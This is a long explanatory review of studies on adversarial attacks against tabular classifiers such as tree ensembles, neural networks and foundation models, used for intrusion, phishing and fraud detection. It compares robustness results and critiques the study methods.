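3. It lowers x2 further, for example to 0.35, and searches back towards the original. This time it meets the boundary at about (0.49, 0.40, 0.90), a change of 0.05, which is the true minimum.

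### The same model under different attacks

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compares all three on four security datasets. The phishing data contain 10,000 web addresses with 48 features. UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT contain network flows with 43 and 10 features respectively, and HIKARI-2021 contains encrypted traffic with 83 features. The researchers standardised the features and tested ten tolerances from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

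They summarise the results in a robustness index, the average accuracy over that range:

RI = (1 / ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at tolerance ε, and ε_max is 0.3. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to 0% has an index of 0.5, and so does one that stays at 50% throughout. Multiplying the index by 0.3 gives the average size of the smallest change the attack found that flipped a record's prediction, counting records misclassified from the start as 0 and records that never flipped as 0.3.

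| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 97.7% | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 96.4% | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
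| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 99.8% | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 99.8% | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost impossible to fool under ZOO but much weaker under Square Attack. Its index under ZOO is 0.980, practically the same as its accuracy without an attack, and the curve of accuracy against tolerance is nearly flat. Under Square Attack, the same model scores 0.362, which means the smallest change that flips a prediction averages about 0.11 standard deviations. Over five random seeds, the gap between the two attacks averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of the four datasets.

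Giving ZOO more queries made little difference on the phishing data. XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200, while the forest's fell from 0.843 to 0.820. The researchers say averaging makes a forest's boundaries smoother, but a forest's score is constant within each box, just as XGBoost's is. The forest's trees were up to 12 levels deep, compared with 6 for XGBoost, so its boxes may be smaller, making a tiny step more likely to cross a threshold.

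They also suggest that ZOO works better with few features, because the forest's index is lower on NF-ToN-IoT than on the phishing data. But the index is even lower on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features.

The most dramatic drop is the forest's on UNSW-NB15, where its accuracy under Square Attack is close to zero at every tolerance above 0.167. Its index of 0.184 means that the smallest change that flips a prediction averages only 0.055 standard deviations. Even these figures probably overstate its robustness, because Square Attack was limited to 150 queries per record and used no information about the trees' structure.

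On the phishing data, a tolerance of 0.3 standard deviations should not push a yes/no feature across a threshold halfway between 0 and 1. Such a feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the threshold is at least one standard deviation from either value. The flipped predictions must therefore come from features with finer steps, such as lengths and percentages, or from thresholds that are not halfway. If training software puts a threshold exactly on an observed value, even a tiny change can cross it. It is unclear from the study which of these made XGBoost so much easier to fool than the forest.

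### Retraining on altered records

The researchers then retrained the models with extra records altered by Square Attack at the full tolerance of 0.3. XGBoost gained most on the phishing data, where its index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755 and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340. Its accuracy was still 32% at a tolerance of 0.167, where the original forest's was almost zero, but only 7% at 0.3. XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump. The second gain is more encouraging because HopSkipJump did not generate the training records.

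The phishing forest got slightly worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. Chance could explain some of the drop, because two separate tests of the undefended forest differed by about half as much (0.793 and 0.769). The researchers think a tolerance of 0.3 was too large for a model that was already fairly robust, and recommend tuning the tolerance.

### More than 99% of altered attacks still detected

Zaro used a corrected edition of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic recorded over five days. Other researchers had found errors in how the original divided traffic into flows and labelled them. After Zaro removed duplicates, 1,715,197 flows remained, each with 82 features.

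The attacker could change only 42 of these features. Zaro's rule was that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim responds. The free features included the number, size and timing of packets sent. The other 40 stayed fixed, including the victim's replies, the protocol and the TCP flags (markers that open, close and manage a connection).

The tolerance also means something different here, because Zaro took logarithms of the features before standardising them. A given tolerance therefore limits the factor by which a value can change, rather than the amount. For the median feature, a tolerance of 0.2 allows a factor of 1.9 and a tolerance of 0.5 allows a factor of 5. At 0.5, a flow with 99 packets could have anywhere from 19 to 499, and for a quarter of the features the factor is 13 or more. Zaro treats 0.5 as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

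Zaro tried several attacks on the trees. The simplest moves one feature at a time by the full tolerance and keeps any change that lowers the score. This can jump over a useful interval between two thresholds, so a second search reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values just above and below them. Finally, Zaro solved the integer programme by Kantchelian and colleagues with the same 42 free features, under constraints that kept whole-number features whole and each average within its minimum and maximum.

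| Search | Tolerance | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, full steps | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Aware of thresholds | 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Aware of thresholds | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Exact | 0.2 | 99.8–99.9% | 100.0% |
| Exact | 0.5 | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% |

Each figure is the share of altered attack flows that the model still detected. The exact results are ranges because the solver left some flows undecided. Each of the five repetitions covered up to 200 flows per attack type. Over all runs, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

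XGBoost has slightly more detections under the exact search than under the threshold-aware one. This would be impossible if both tests used the same flows and rules, so they must have differed in some detail, such as how they counted flows the model already missed. The difference is too small to matter here.

Depending on the attack and tolerance, 74% to 93% of the altered flows had inconsistent values, such as a bytes-per-second figure that didn't equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro repeated the one-feature search, recalculating the dependent values after every step. At a tolerance of 0.5, the forest still detected 99.7% and XGBoost 99.4%.

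### What differed between the two tests

| | *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attacker can change | all | 42 of 82 |
| Scaling | standard deviations | standard deviations of logarithms |
| Largest tolerance | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Records attacked | both classes | attack flows only |
| What counts as robust | the correct label | an alert, with about 1% false alarms |
| Strongest attack on trees | random search, 150 queries | exact |

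Attack strength cannot explain the disagreement, because Zaro's exact search was much stronger than the random search but found far fewer flips. Stronger attacks on the UNSW-NB15 models would, if anything, widen the gap.

How the data were split also has little effect. Both studies chose test records at random, which can put nearly identical flows from one attack in both the training and the test set. Zaro therefore also trained on the earliest 70% of flows and tested on the latest 30%. The forest still detected 98.5% of flows and XGBoost 98.2% under the most damaging of the simpler attacks, at tolerances up to 0.2.

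When a test attacks both classes, normal flows turned into false alarms also lower accuracy, but Zaro's measure excludes them. This could matter on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, where half of the sampled flows are normal. It can't explain the forest's collapse on UNSW-NB15, because an accuracy near zero means that almost every malicious flow also escaped detection.

Zaro's cut-off for raising an alert probably makes evasion harder. Suppose 99% of normal flows have an attack score below 0.02, and the cut-off is set there so that only the remaining 1% raise false alerts. An attacker whose flow scores 0.99 then has to lower the score below 0.02, rather than just below the usual cut-off of 0.5. In a related test, Zaro observed that the 1% cut-off was low enough to flag every flow the model rated more likely to be an attack than not. Neither study varied only the cut-off, so the size of the effect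 is unknown.

Scaling could have a very large effect because traffic features are uneven. Suppose the durations in a dataset have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and one flow lasts a thousandth of a second. A tolerance of 0.3 standard deviations allows an extra six seconds, which makes the flow about 6,000 times as long. If durations are log-scaled and the tolerance allows a factor of 5, the same flow can grow only to about five thousandths of a second. A tolerance of 0.3 on the original scale can therefore allow a much larger change than a tolerance of 0.5 on the log scale.

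### A forest that collapses at 0.01

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their forest, trained on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices, was 99.98% accurate. Accuracy fell to 26.8% at a tolerance of 0.01 standard deviations and was 26.6% at both 0.05 and 0.1.

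A forest has no gradients, so Raj and colleagues used the gradients of a neural network trained for the same task. They moved every feature by the full tolerance in the direction that increased the network's error, and gave the altered flows to the forest. They concluded that the thresholds in trees make forests brittle, and recommended neural networks instead. Their network kept 95.5% accuracy at a tolerance of 0.01.

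Under attack, the forest probably gave nearly every flow the same label, although Raj and colleagues write that it failed on benign traffic in particular. Its accuracy was 26.8%, and 26.9% of the test flows (66,299 of 246,283) are benign, so a model that labelled every flow benign would have almost the same accuracy. That model would also have a weighted F1 score of 0.114, close to the forest's 0.116.

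Real thresholds could cause this. The features include each flow's identification number, ports and recording time. Attacks in such datasets often happen in separate sessions, so a forest can learn to recognise them by their recording times. If those times had a standard deviation of one day, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow a shift of 14 minutes, perhaps enough to move a flow out of the attack session. A detector that relied on recording time would be useless in practice even without an adversary.

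A mistake in preparing the altered flows could produce the same pattern. If the flows were scaled differently from the forest's training data, the forest would fail at the smallest tolerance, and larger tolerances would make no difference. Sending unaltered flows through the same steps would show whether this happened.

Zaro's results also make it hard to blame thresholds in general. The forest still detected 100.0% of the altered flows when Zaro also tried gradients from a separate neural network, at a tolerance of 0.5. The one-feature search reduced the detection rate of a convolutional neural network to 18.7%, so Zaro's ranking of forests and neural networks was the reverse of Raj and colleagues'.

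### Which features the attacker can change

Zaro did not expect the trees to hold up so well, and suggests that many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change, such as the victim's replies. This is plausible, but Zaro did not check it. A direct test would let the attacker change all 82 features and rerun the exact search on the same models.

Restricting the features an attacker can change does not by itself protect a detector. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026), the attacker directly controlled only a flow's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent, and relied on substitute models because it had no access to the detector. XGBoost's detection of floods from many machines still fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on another. Average detection under attack was 53% for the random forest and 64% for XGBoost.

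But these detectors had only 13 features, and the attacker could influence eight of them. It controlled three directly, and five others, such as packets per second, depend on those three. The changes were also not held to a small fixed tolerance. The average change in duration was at most about 1.2 seconds, which may be many times the length of a short flow.

Phishing gives clearer evidence of how much one unprotected feature can matter. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) used 11,055 websites with 30 features. Each feature is −1 if it looks suspicious, 0 if neutral and 1 if legitimate, so changes can't be fractional and researchers don't have to choose a scaling.

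Their attacker can only make features look more legitimate, and each change has a cost. Changing something on the page, such as its links or security certificate, costs 1 per step. Changing the domain's age or the site's traffic costs 4 per step, because that takes weeks or months. The search tests combinations of changes in order of total cost, so the first one that flips the prediction is the lowest-cost one that can.

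The median cost of fooling the detector was 2 for a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees and logistic regression. With a budget of 4, an attacker could make the tree ensembles miss about 97% to 98% of the phishing sites they had detected. Three features accounted for 82% to 89% of the changes made to sites that fooled the tree ensembles.

Allagan and colleagues then limited the models to eight features, most of which are expensive to change. The forest's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.0%, but the median cost of fooling it stayed at 2. The eight still included the security certificate, and nearly every successful attack began by changing it.

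The restriction helped only when attackers were also barred from making the expensive features look fully legitimate. Attackers then could not disguise 17% to 19% of sites from the tree ensembles within a budget of 18. The gain came from sites whose certificate already looked legitimate, because the attacker could not improve it. For the other sites, the median cost of evasion was still 2.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how much effort it takes to change features, not on the type of model. They prove that if a given share of phishing sites can be disguised with a single change of the lowest-effort kind, no model can make those sites harder to disguise. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the share can depend on the model. They tested only undefended models, so robust training might still reduce the share.

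### Adding rules after the attack

As in the German credit tests, attacks designed for images often create impossible records. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much this matters for CatBoost, another package for boosted trees. Their detector used only four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. They attacked 1,000 flows in three ways:

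| Attack | Predictions changed, no rules | Predictions changed, with rules |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |

Without rules that round values in whole-number columns and keep exactly one category active, the HopSkipJump attack put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a similar effect on network data, where forcing altered records to be valid cut the severity of most attacks by 52% to almost 100%.

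Valid flips may be more common than the smaller numbers suggest. Silva and colleagues applied the rules only after each attack had finished, so the correction may have undone a flip that a better search could have kept. They also tried A2PM, which follows the rules throughout the attack. It changes numeric values by at most 20% and replaces categories with ones that occur in the data. A2PM changed 89.2% of this detector's predictions, more than an attack that ignored the data's format.

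These flows are valid only in format. An attacker may be unable to change the protocol or connection state without breaking the attack, and Zaro's rules forbid changing the protocol. The CatBoost detector relied heavily on protocol and connection state because it had only two other features.

Silva and colleagues' overall robustness score runs from 0 to 100 and gives unrealistic changes very little weight, so a high score does not always mean that the model resisted an attack. In the worst case, the detector scores 13 under the attacks with rules and 73 under those without. The attacks without rules still changed most of its predictions, but those changes counted for little in the score because the flows were impossible.

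### Attacks absent from the training data

Zaro mainly tested whether a model that withstands altered versions of known attacks will also recognise new ones. Zaro removed one type of attack at a time from the training data, retrained the models and tested them on the missing type, keeping the rate of false alarms the same.

| Attack type missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
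| Flooding from one source | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Flooding from many sources | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% |

The two models are almost equally robust to small changes, but the forest detects nearly twice as many unfamiliar attacks. Both still recognise one kind of flooding attack after training on the other, probably because the two kinds of flooding produce similar traffic. A port scan, which checks a machine for open entry points, may lie far from every attack in the training data. An exact search around known attacks, at any reasonable tolerance, cannot reveal that a model misses attacks this far away.

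On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the averages were higher, at 83.3% for the forest and 71.0% for XGBoost, but still well below the 99% both models achieved on slightly altered known attacks. Results for individual attack types can depend heavily on which flows are in the training sample. The forest detected more than 80% of the unfamiliar port scans in two of Zaro's five repetitions on the first dataset, but only 23% to 26% in the other three.

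## Neural, linear and kernel models on the same kind of data

Zaro ranked forests and neural networks in the opposite order from Raj and colleagues, but their tests differ in too many ways to settle which kind of model is more fragile. A fair comparison would use the same records, scaling and tolerance for every model. The models should also be about equally accurate, because a model that makes many mistakes before the attack has fewer correct predictions to lose. The hardest condition to meet is that every model should face an attack of about the same strength.

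### Attacks of equal strength

For a linear model with the score F(x) = w·x + b, the best attack is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which shifts every feature by ε in the harmful direction. It changes the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. If the features stay within their ranges, the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the prediction is therefore

|F(x)| / Σ|wᵢ|

In a linear model with weights of 2, −1 and 1, for example, a record that scores 0.6 changes class at a perturbation of 0.6 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.15 per feature. The integer programme is equally exact for trees, so researchers can compare trees and linear models without worrying about attack quality.

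The 2016 ranking put trees at a disadvantage because they faced an exact attack, while the neural network and the kernel machine faced only approximate ones. A finding that trees are more robust despite facing a stronger attack, as in Zaro's tests, is more reliable.

The bias runs the other way when researchers use the same package of attacks on every model, because they attack the networks with both gradient-based methods and random search but the trees with random search alone.

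A gradient attack can fail on a model that has gradients even if the model isn't robust. Yadav and colleagues found an extreme case with a fast approximation to a kernel machine, tested on images of Japanese characters. At a tolerance of 20/255, a gradient attack left its accuracy at 81%, while an attack that estimated the gradient from random trial changes reduced it to 9%.

### Adult income and breast cancer without trees

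In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks, all of which need gradients, on eleven datasets, including Adult and the diagnostic breast cancer data but not German credit. They tested no tree ensembles, only logistic regression, a plain neural network, and two transformers, which are networks that learn how much weight to give each feature based on the others.

Three of the attacks work within a fixed tolerance. FGSM takes one full-size gradient step, BIM takes several smaller steps, and PGD does the same as BIM but from a random starting point. The table shows the tolerance at which each attack's success rate levelled off, with features scaled to between 0 and 1.

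| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 83.4% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adult | Plain network | 83.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult | TabTransformer | 83.3% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adult | FT-Transformer | 79.9% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | 93.9% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Breast cancer | Plain network | 97.4% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
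| Breast cancer | TabTransformer | 90.4% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Breast cancer | FT-Transformer | 97.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

A success rate can level off while it is still low, so these tolerances cannot be used to rank the models by vulnerability. He and colleagues also plotted the success rates and concluded that logistic regression was the most vulnerable model on the numerical datasets. This may be partly because FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear model but only an approximate attack on the others.

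Results for the FT-Transformer show how much an attack's settings can matter. On the breast cancer data, BIM's success rate against it fell from about 35% to almost 0% at the largest tolerance, 1. At that tolerance an attacker could turn any record into any other, so an exact attack would flip every prediction. He and colleagues found that BIM's steps were too large, and that its success rate stayed high with more and smaller steps.

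Their formula for the success rate also counts records that the model misclassified before the attack. On Adult, an attack that changed nothing would therefore have a success rate of about 17% against three of the models and 20% against the FT-Transformer.

PGD seemed to need much larger changes than BIM to fool the FT-Transformer on the breast cancer data, with an average ℓ2 distance of 2.11 compared with 0.34. Most of this gap is probably because He and colleagues used the different tolerances listed in the table, 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM. They attribute the gap to PGD's search method and describe 0.3 as the standard tolerance for both, but if 30 features each move by at most 0.3, the ℓ2 distance cannot exceed 0.3 × √30, or about 1.64.

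On Adult, PGD was also the only attack that regularly changed the neural networks' category columns, and it altered about half of them. Its random start may be the cause. A random shift moves half of the zeros and ones out of range, and the attack then moves those back, but the other half keep fractional values that match no real category.

### Forests and XGBoost beside foundation models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested trees and neural networks on the same records. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. To classify a record from a new dataset, it reads that record together with a set of labelled records, called the context, and needs no further training. The two foundation models in the study, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, used contexts of up to 10,000 records.

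The datasets cover loan defaults, phishing addresses and deaths in intensive care. Each has rules that altered records must obey. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than the full web address, and an applicant cannot change the loan features that the lender controls.

The main attack, CAA, has two stages. The first follows the gradient and repairs the record after each step to satisfy the rules. The second is a genetic algorithm that favours altered records that are close to the original, satisfy the rules and lower the model's confidence in the correct class. Only the second stage works on trees. The tolerance was 0.5, but Djilani and colleagues do not say which distance they used.

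Each cell gives the share of defaults, phishing addresses or deaths that the model detected before and under attack. The last five models are ordinary neural networks.

| Model | Loan defaults | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6%, 27.5% | 95.9%, 48.3% | 49.3%, 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9%, 10.3% | 97.4%, 16.3% | 80.4%, 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7%, 9.0% | 97.1%, 25.2% | 70.7%, 30.8% |
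| TabICL | 59.6%, 10.2% | 96.7%, 20.2% | 75.5%, 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0%, 52.6% | 93.3%, 56.9% | 77.6%, 63.6% |
| VIME | 67.1%, 2.8% | 92.5%, 47.1% | 72.3%, 50.3% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2%, 5.6% | 93.6%, 8.3% | 75.5%, 46.0% |
| RLN | 68.1%, 0.0% | 94.4%, 10.6% | 77.5%, 60.9% |
| TabNet | 67.5%, 0.3% | 93.4%, 9.1% | 79.7%, 5.5% |

Neither trees nor neural networks are consistently more robust. On every dataset, the best model (STG) and the worst (RLN, TabTransformer or TabNet) are both ordinary neural networks. The foundation models are within nine percentage points of XGBoost under attack on all three datasets.

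STG learns which features to ignore. If it ignores most of the features that an attacker can change, that would explain its robustness, but Djilani and colleagues did not test this.

The forest's poor result on intensive care is partly due to its cut-off for predicting death. Before the attack, it detected only 49% of deaths, compared with 80% for XGBoost, but 48% of the deaths it predicted were real, compared with 29% for XGBoost. The forest predicted death less often, so a lower cut-off would probably raise its detection rate both before and under attack.

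After robust training on a fourth dataset, about home-equity credit, TabNet scored 100% under attack, but only because it labeled every record positive.

### Records that fool more than one model

Djilani and colleagues then tested each model on the records they had altered to fool the others. The table shows the share of positive records that the two tree ensembles still detected. For records altered to fool the neural networks, it shows only the result for the network, out of five, whose records lowered that share the most.

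| Model used to make the records | Loans: forest, XGBoost | Phishing: forest, XGBoost | Intensive care: forest, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered records) | 64.6%, 67.9% | 95.9%, 97.4% | 49.3%, 80.4% |
| The attacked model itself | 27.5%, 10.3% | 48.3%, 16.3% | 11.0%, 35.7% |
| The other tree ensemble | 39.2%, 42.1% | 78.8%, 63.0% | 33.6%, 72.3% |
| Most damaging neural network | 6.5%, 10.2% | 76.3%, 46.6% | 11.9%, 60.8% |
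| TabPFNv2 | 30.8%, 32.7% | 82.2%, 53.1% | 29.0%, 57.3% |
| TabICL | 34.8%, 36.8% | 86.5%, 61.3% | 27.7%, 56.7% |

On the loan data, records made to fool VIME reduced the forest's detection rate to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% when the attack targeted the forest directly. The direct attack therefore missed many changes that would have fooled the forest. The forest ranked second in robustness under the direct attack, but at 6.5% it ranks below XGBoost and both foundation models.

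The other figures for trees may also be too high. When Djilani and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm more steps, the change had the most effect on the phishing data and for the two tree ensembles. An exact attack would show whether the figures are too high, but some of the loan rules are nonlinear and would be difficult to include in the integer programme.

An attacker without access to the forest could not rely on getting results as good as those from VIME. The forest still had a detection rate of 55.4% on loan records made on STG, and no other model's records were nearly as effective as the direct attack on the phishing data.

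Foundation models are convenient substitutes because the attacker needs only a sample of labelled records and does not have to train anything. Records made on either foundation model did more damage than those made on the other tree ensemble in five of the six comparisons.

Attacks also transfer from trees to foundation models. Adversarial records crafted against XGBoost reduced TabPFNv2's detection rate to 28.8% on loan data, 62.5% on phishing data and 50.4% on intensive care data. Attacking TabPFNv2 directly reduced it much further, to 9.0%, 25.2% and 30.8%.

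Djilani and colleagues also made foundation models more robust without retraining them, by replacing records in the context with altered versions that kept the correct labels. This raised TabPFNv2's detection rate under attack on the loan data from 9.0% to 41.2%, with no loss on unaltered records. Adjusting the model's weights instead raised it only to 12.0%. However, the defence depends on using a strong attack to make the altered records. When they used the gradient stage alone, the detection rate under the full attack was only 14.7%.

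### Kernel machines

Like the kernel machine in the 2016 study, these models score a record x by its similarity to stored training records xᵢ:

F(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K measures similarity, and the weights αᵢ determine how much each stored record raises or lowers the score. Kernel ridge regression, a standard kernel model, uses a fixed measure of similarity. A recursive feature machine learns which features to weight most when comparing records.

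Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks. Their evidence comes mainly from images, where the advantage reached 40 percentage points in tasks with several classes. Their results on tabular data, where they used the rule-following attack CaFA, are mixed. The table gives accuracy before the attack and at three tolerances.

| Dataset | Model | Before | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
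|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Neural network | 84.3% | 64.2% | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Adult | Kernel ridge regression | 72.4% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 40.0% |
| Adult | Recursive feature machine | 80.8% | 38.0% | 33.7% | 30.4% |
| Phishing | Neural network | 94.8% | 42.0% | 38.1% | 31.5% |
| Phishing | Kernel ridge regression | 92.6% | 31.1% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
| Phishing | Recursive feature machine | 95.2% | 63.5% | 56.4% | 41.8% |
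| Bank marketing | Neural network | 87.8% | 84.3% | 80.8% | 64.6% |
| Bank marketing | Kernel ridge regression | 89.7% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Bank marketing | Recursive feature machine | 89.7% | 75.0% | 66.2% | 70.8% |

The neural network is clearly the most robust model on Adult. On each of the other two datasets, one kernel model is more robust than the network at every tolerance, but it is not the same kernel model on both. These results therefore don't show whether a kernel machine would be safer than a neural network on a new dataset.

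The Adult models also differ in accuracy. Kernel ridge regression was right 72.4% of the time before the attack, which is worse than always predicting "low income" (about 75%).

Some of the accuracies rise with the tolerance, which could not happen if an exact attack had used the same records each time. Yadav and colleagues count only altered records that satisfy the rules CaFA found in the data, so each accuracy may be measured on a different set of records. They acknowledge that attacks developed for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this is unlikely. They did not test trees, but suggest a comparison with boosted trees as future work.

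### Passing a network's robustness to trees

In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to make trees more robust. They criticised earlier studies for using breast cancer data, because patients have no reason to fool a diagnosis and could hardly alter measurements that come from a doctor's images. They chose three fraud datasets instead and priced each change an attacker could make. For example, a new Yahoo address costs $0.12, while an EarthLink address costs $50 because the attacker has to buy internet service to get one.

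An embedding represents each category as a list of numbers, which a network learns during training. The method has four steps:

1. It divides each numerical feature into ten ranges, so that every feature is categorical.
2. It trains a network by alternating between two tasks. It adjusts the embeddings to reduce errors on attacked records, and the rest of the network to reduce errors on ordinary ones. The attacks have to stay within a budget.
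3. It merges categories whose embeddings are very close and gives them the average of their embeddings.
4. It trains an ordinary forest or boosted ensemble on the merged embeddings.

The merging step is necessary because a tree can put a threshold between any two different numbers, however close they are. Suppose Gmail and Yahoo addresses have embeddings of 0.50 and 0.51. A tree could split at 0.505, and an attacker could cross that threshold for a few cents. If merging sets both embeddings to 0.505, no threshold can separate them, so switching between them has no effect. An EarthLink address can keep a separate embedding, so the tree can still use it as a sign of an honest customer.

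Kireev and colleagues attacked the models using the search from the 2022 study of costs and profits. The attacker tries to make fraud look legitimate. The table gives accuracy before and under attack on data with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate records. LightGBM is another package for boosted trees.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Ordinary training | Robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
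| Online payments, $10 | Random forest | 83.6%, 48.0% | 81.0%, 81.0% |
| Online payments, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2%, 53.9% | 79.3%, 78.5% |
| Online payments, $10 | CatBoost | 76.5%, 51.1% | 76.1%, 72.0% |
| Bank accounts, $1 | Random forest | 72.3%, 42.8% | 65.8%, 65.8% |
| Bank accounts, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1%, 49.2% | 68.1%, 67.5% |
| Bank accounts, $1 | CatBoost | 74.4%, 48.2% | 67.2%, 67.2% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | Random forest | 78.0%, 55.2% | 73.4%, 66.7% |
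| Simulated card payments, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1%, 69.9% | 79.6%, 72.5% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | CatBoost | 83.3%, 71.7% | 79.7%, 71.9% |

The undefended forest's 48.0% accuracy on online payments overstates how well it detects altered frauds, because the attacker changes only fraudulent payments and the forest still classifies legitimate ones as well as before. If it was about equally accurate on both classes before the attack, it detected only about one in eight of the altered frauds.

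Robust embeddings work best on online payments, where they raise the forest's accuracy under attack by 33 percentage points and lower its ordinary accuracy by only 2.6. On bank accounts, they lower ordinary accuracy by six to seven points. On the simulated card payments, they lower CatBoost's ordinary accuracy by 3.6 points and raise its accuracy under attack by only 0.2, so they are worthwhile there only if nearly every fraudster attacks the model.

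Robust splitting also made a forest as accurate under attack as before it, but accuracy was only 69.0% on online payments and 61.3% on bank accounts. The method applies the same tolerance to every change, so it cannot distinguish a cheap change of email address from an expensive one.

Two of the forests with robust embeddings lost no accuracy under attack, possibly because the embeddings did not reflect any change within the attacker's budget. A forest trained without the changeable features would also lose no accuracy, but the main results do not include one. Comparing its accuracy with theirs would show how much useful information the embeddings preserve.
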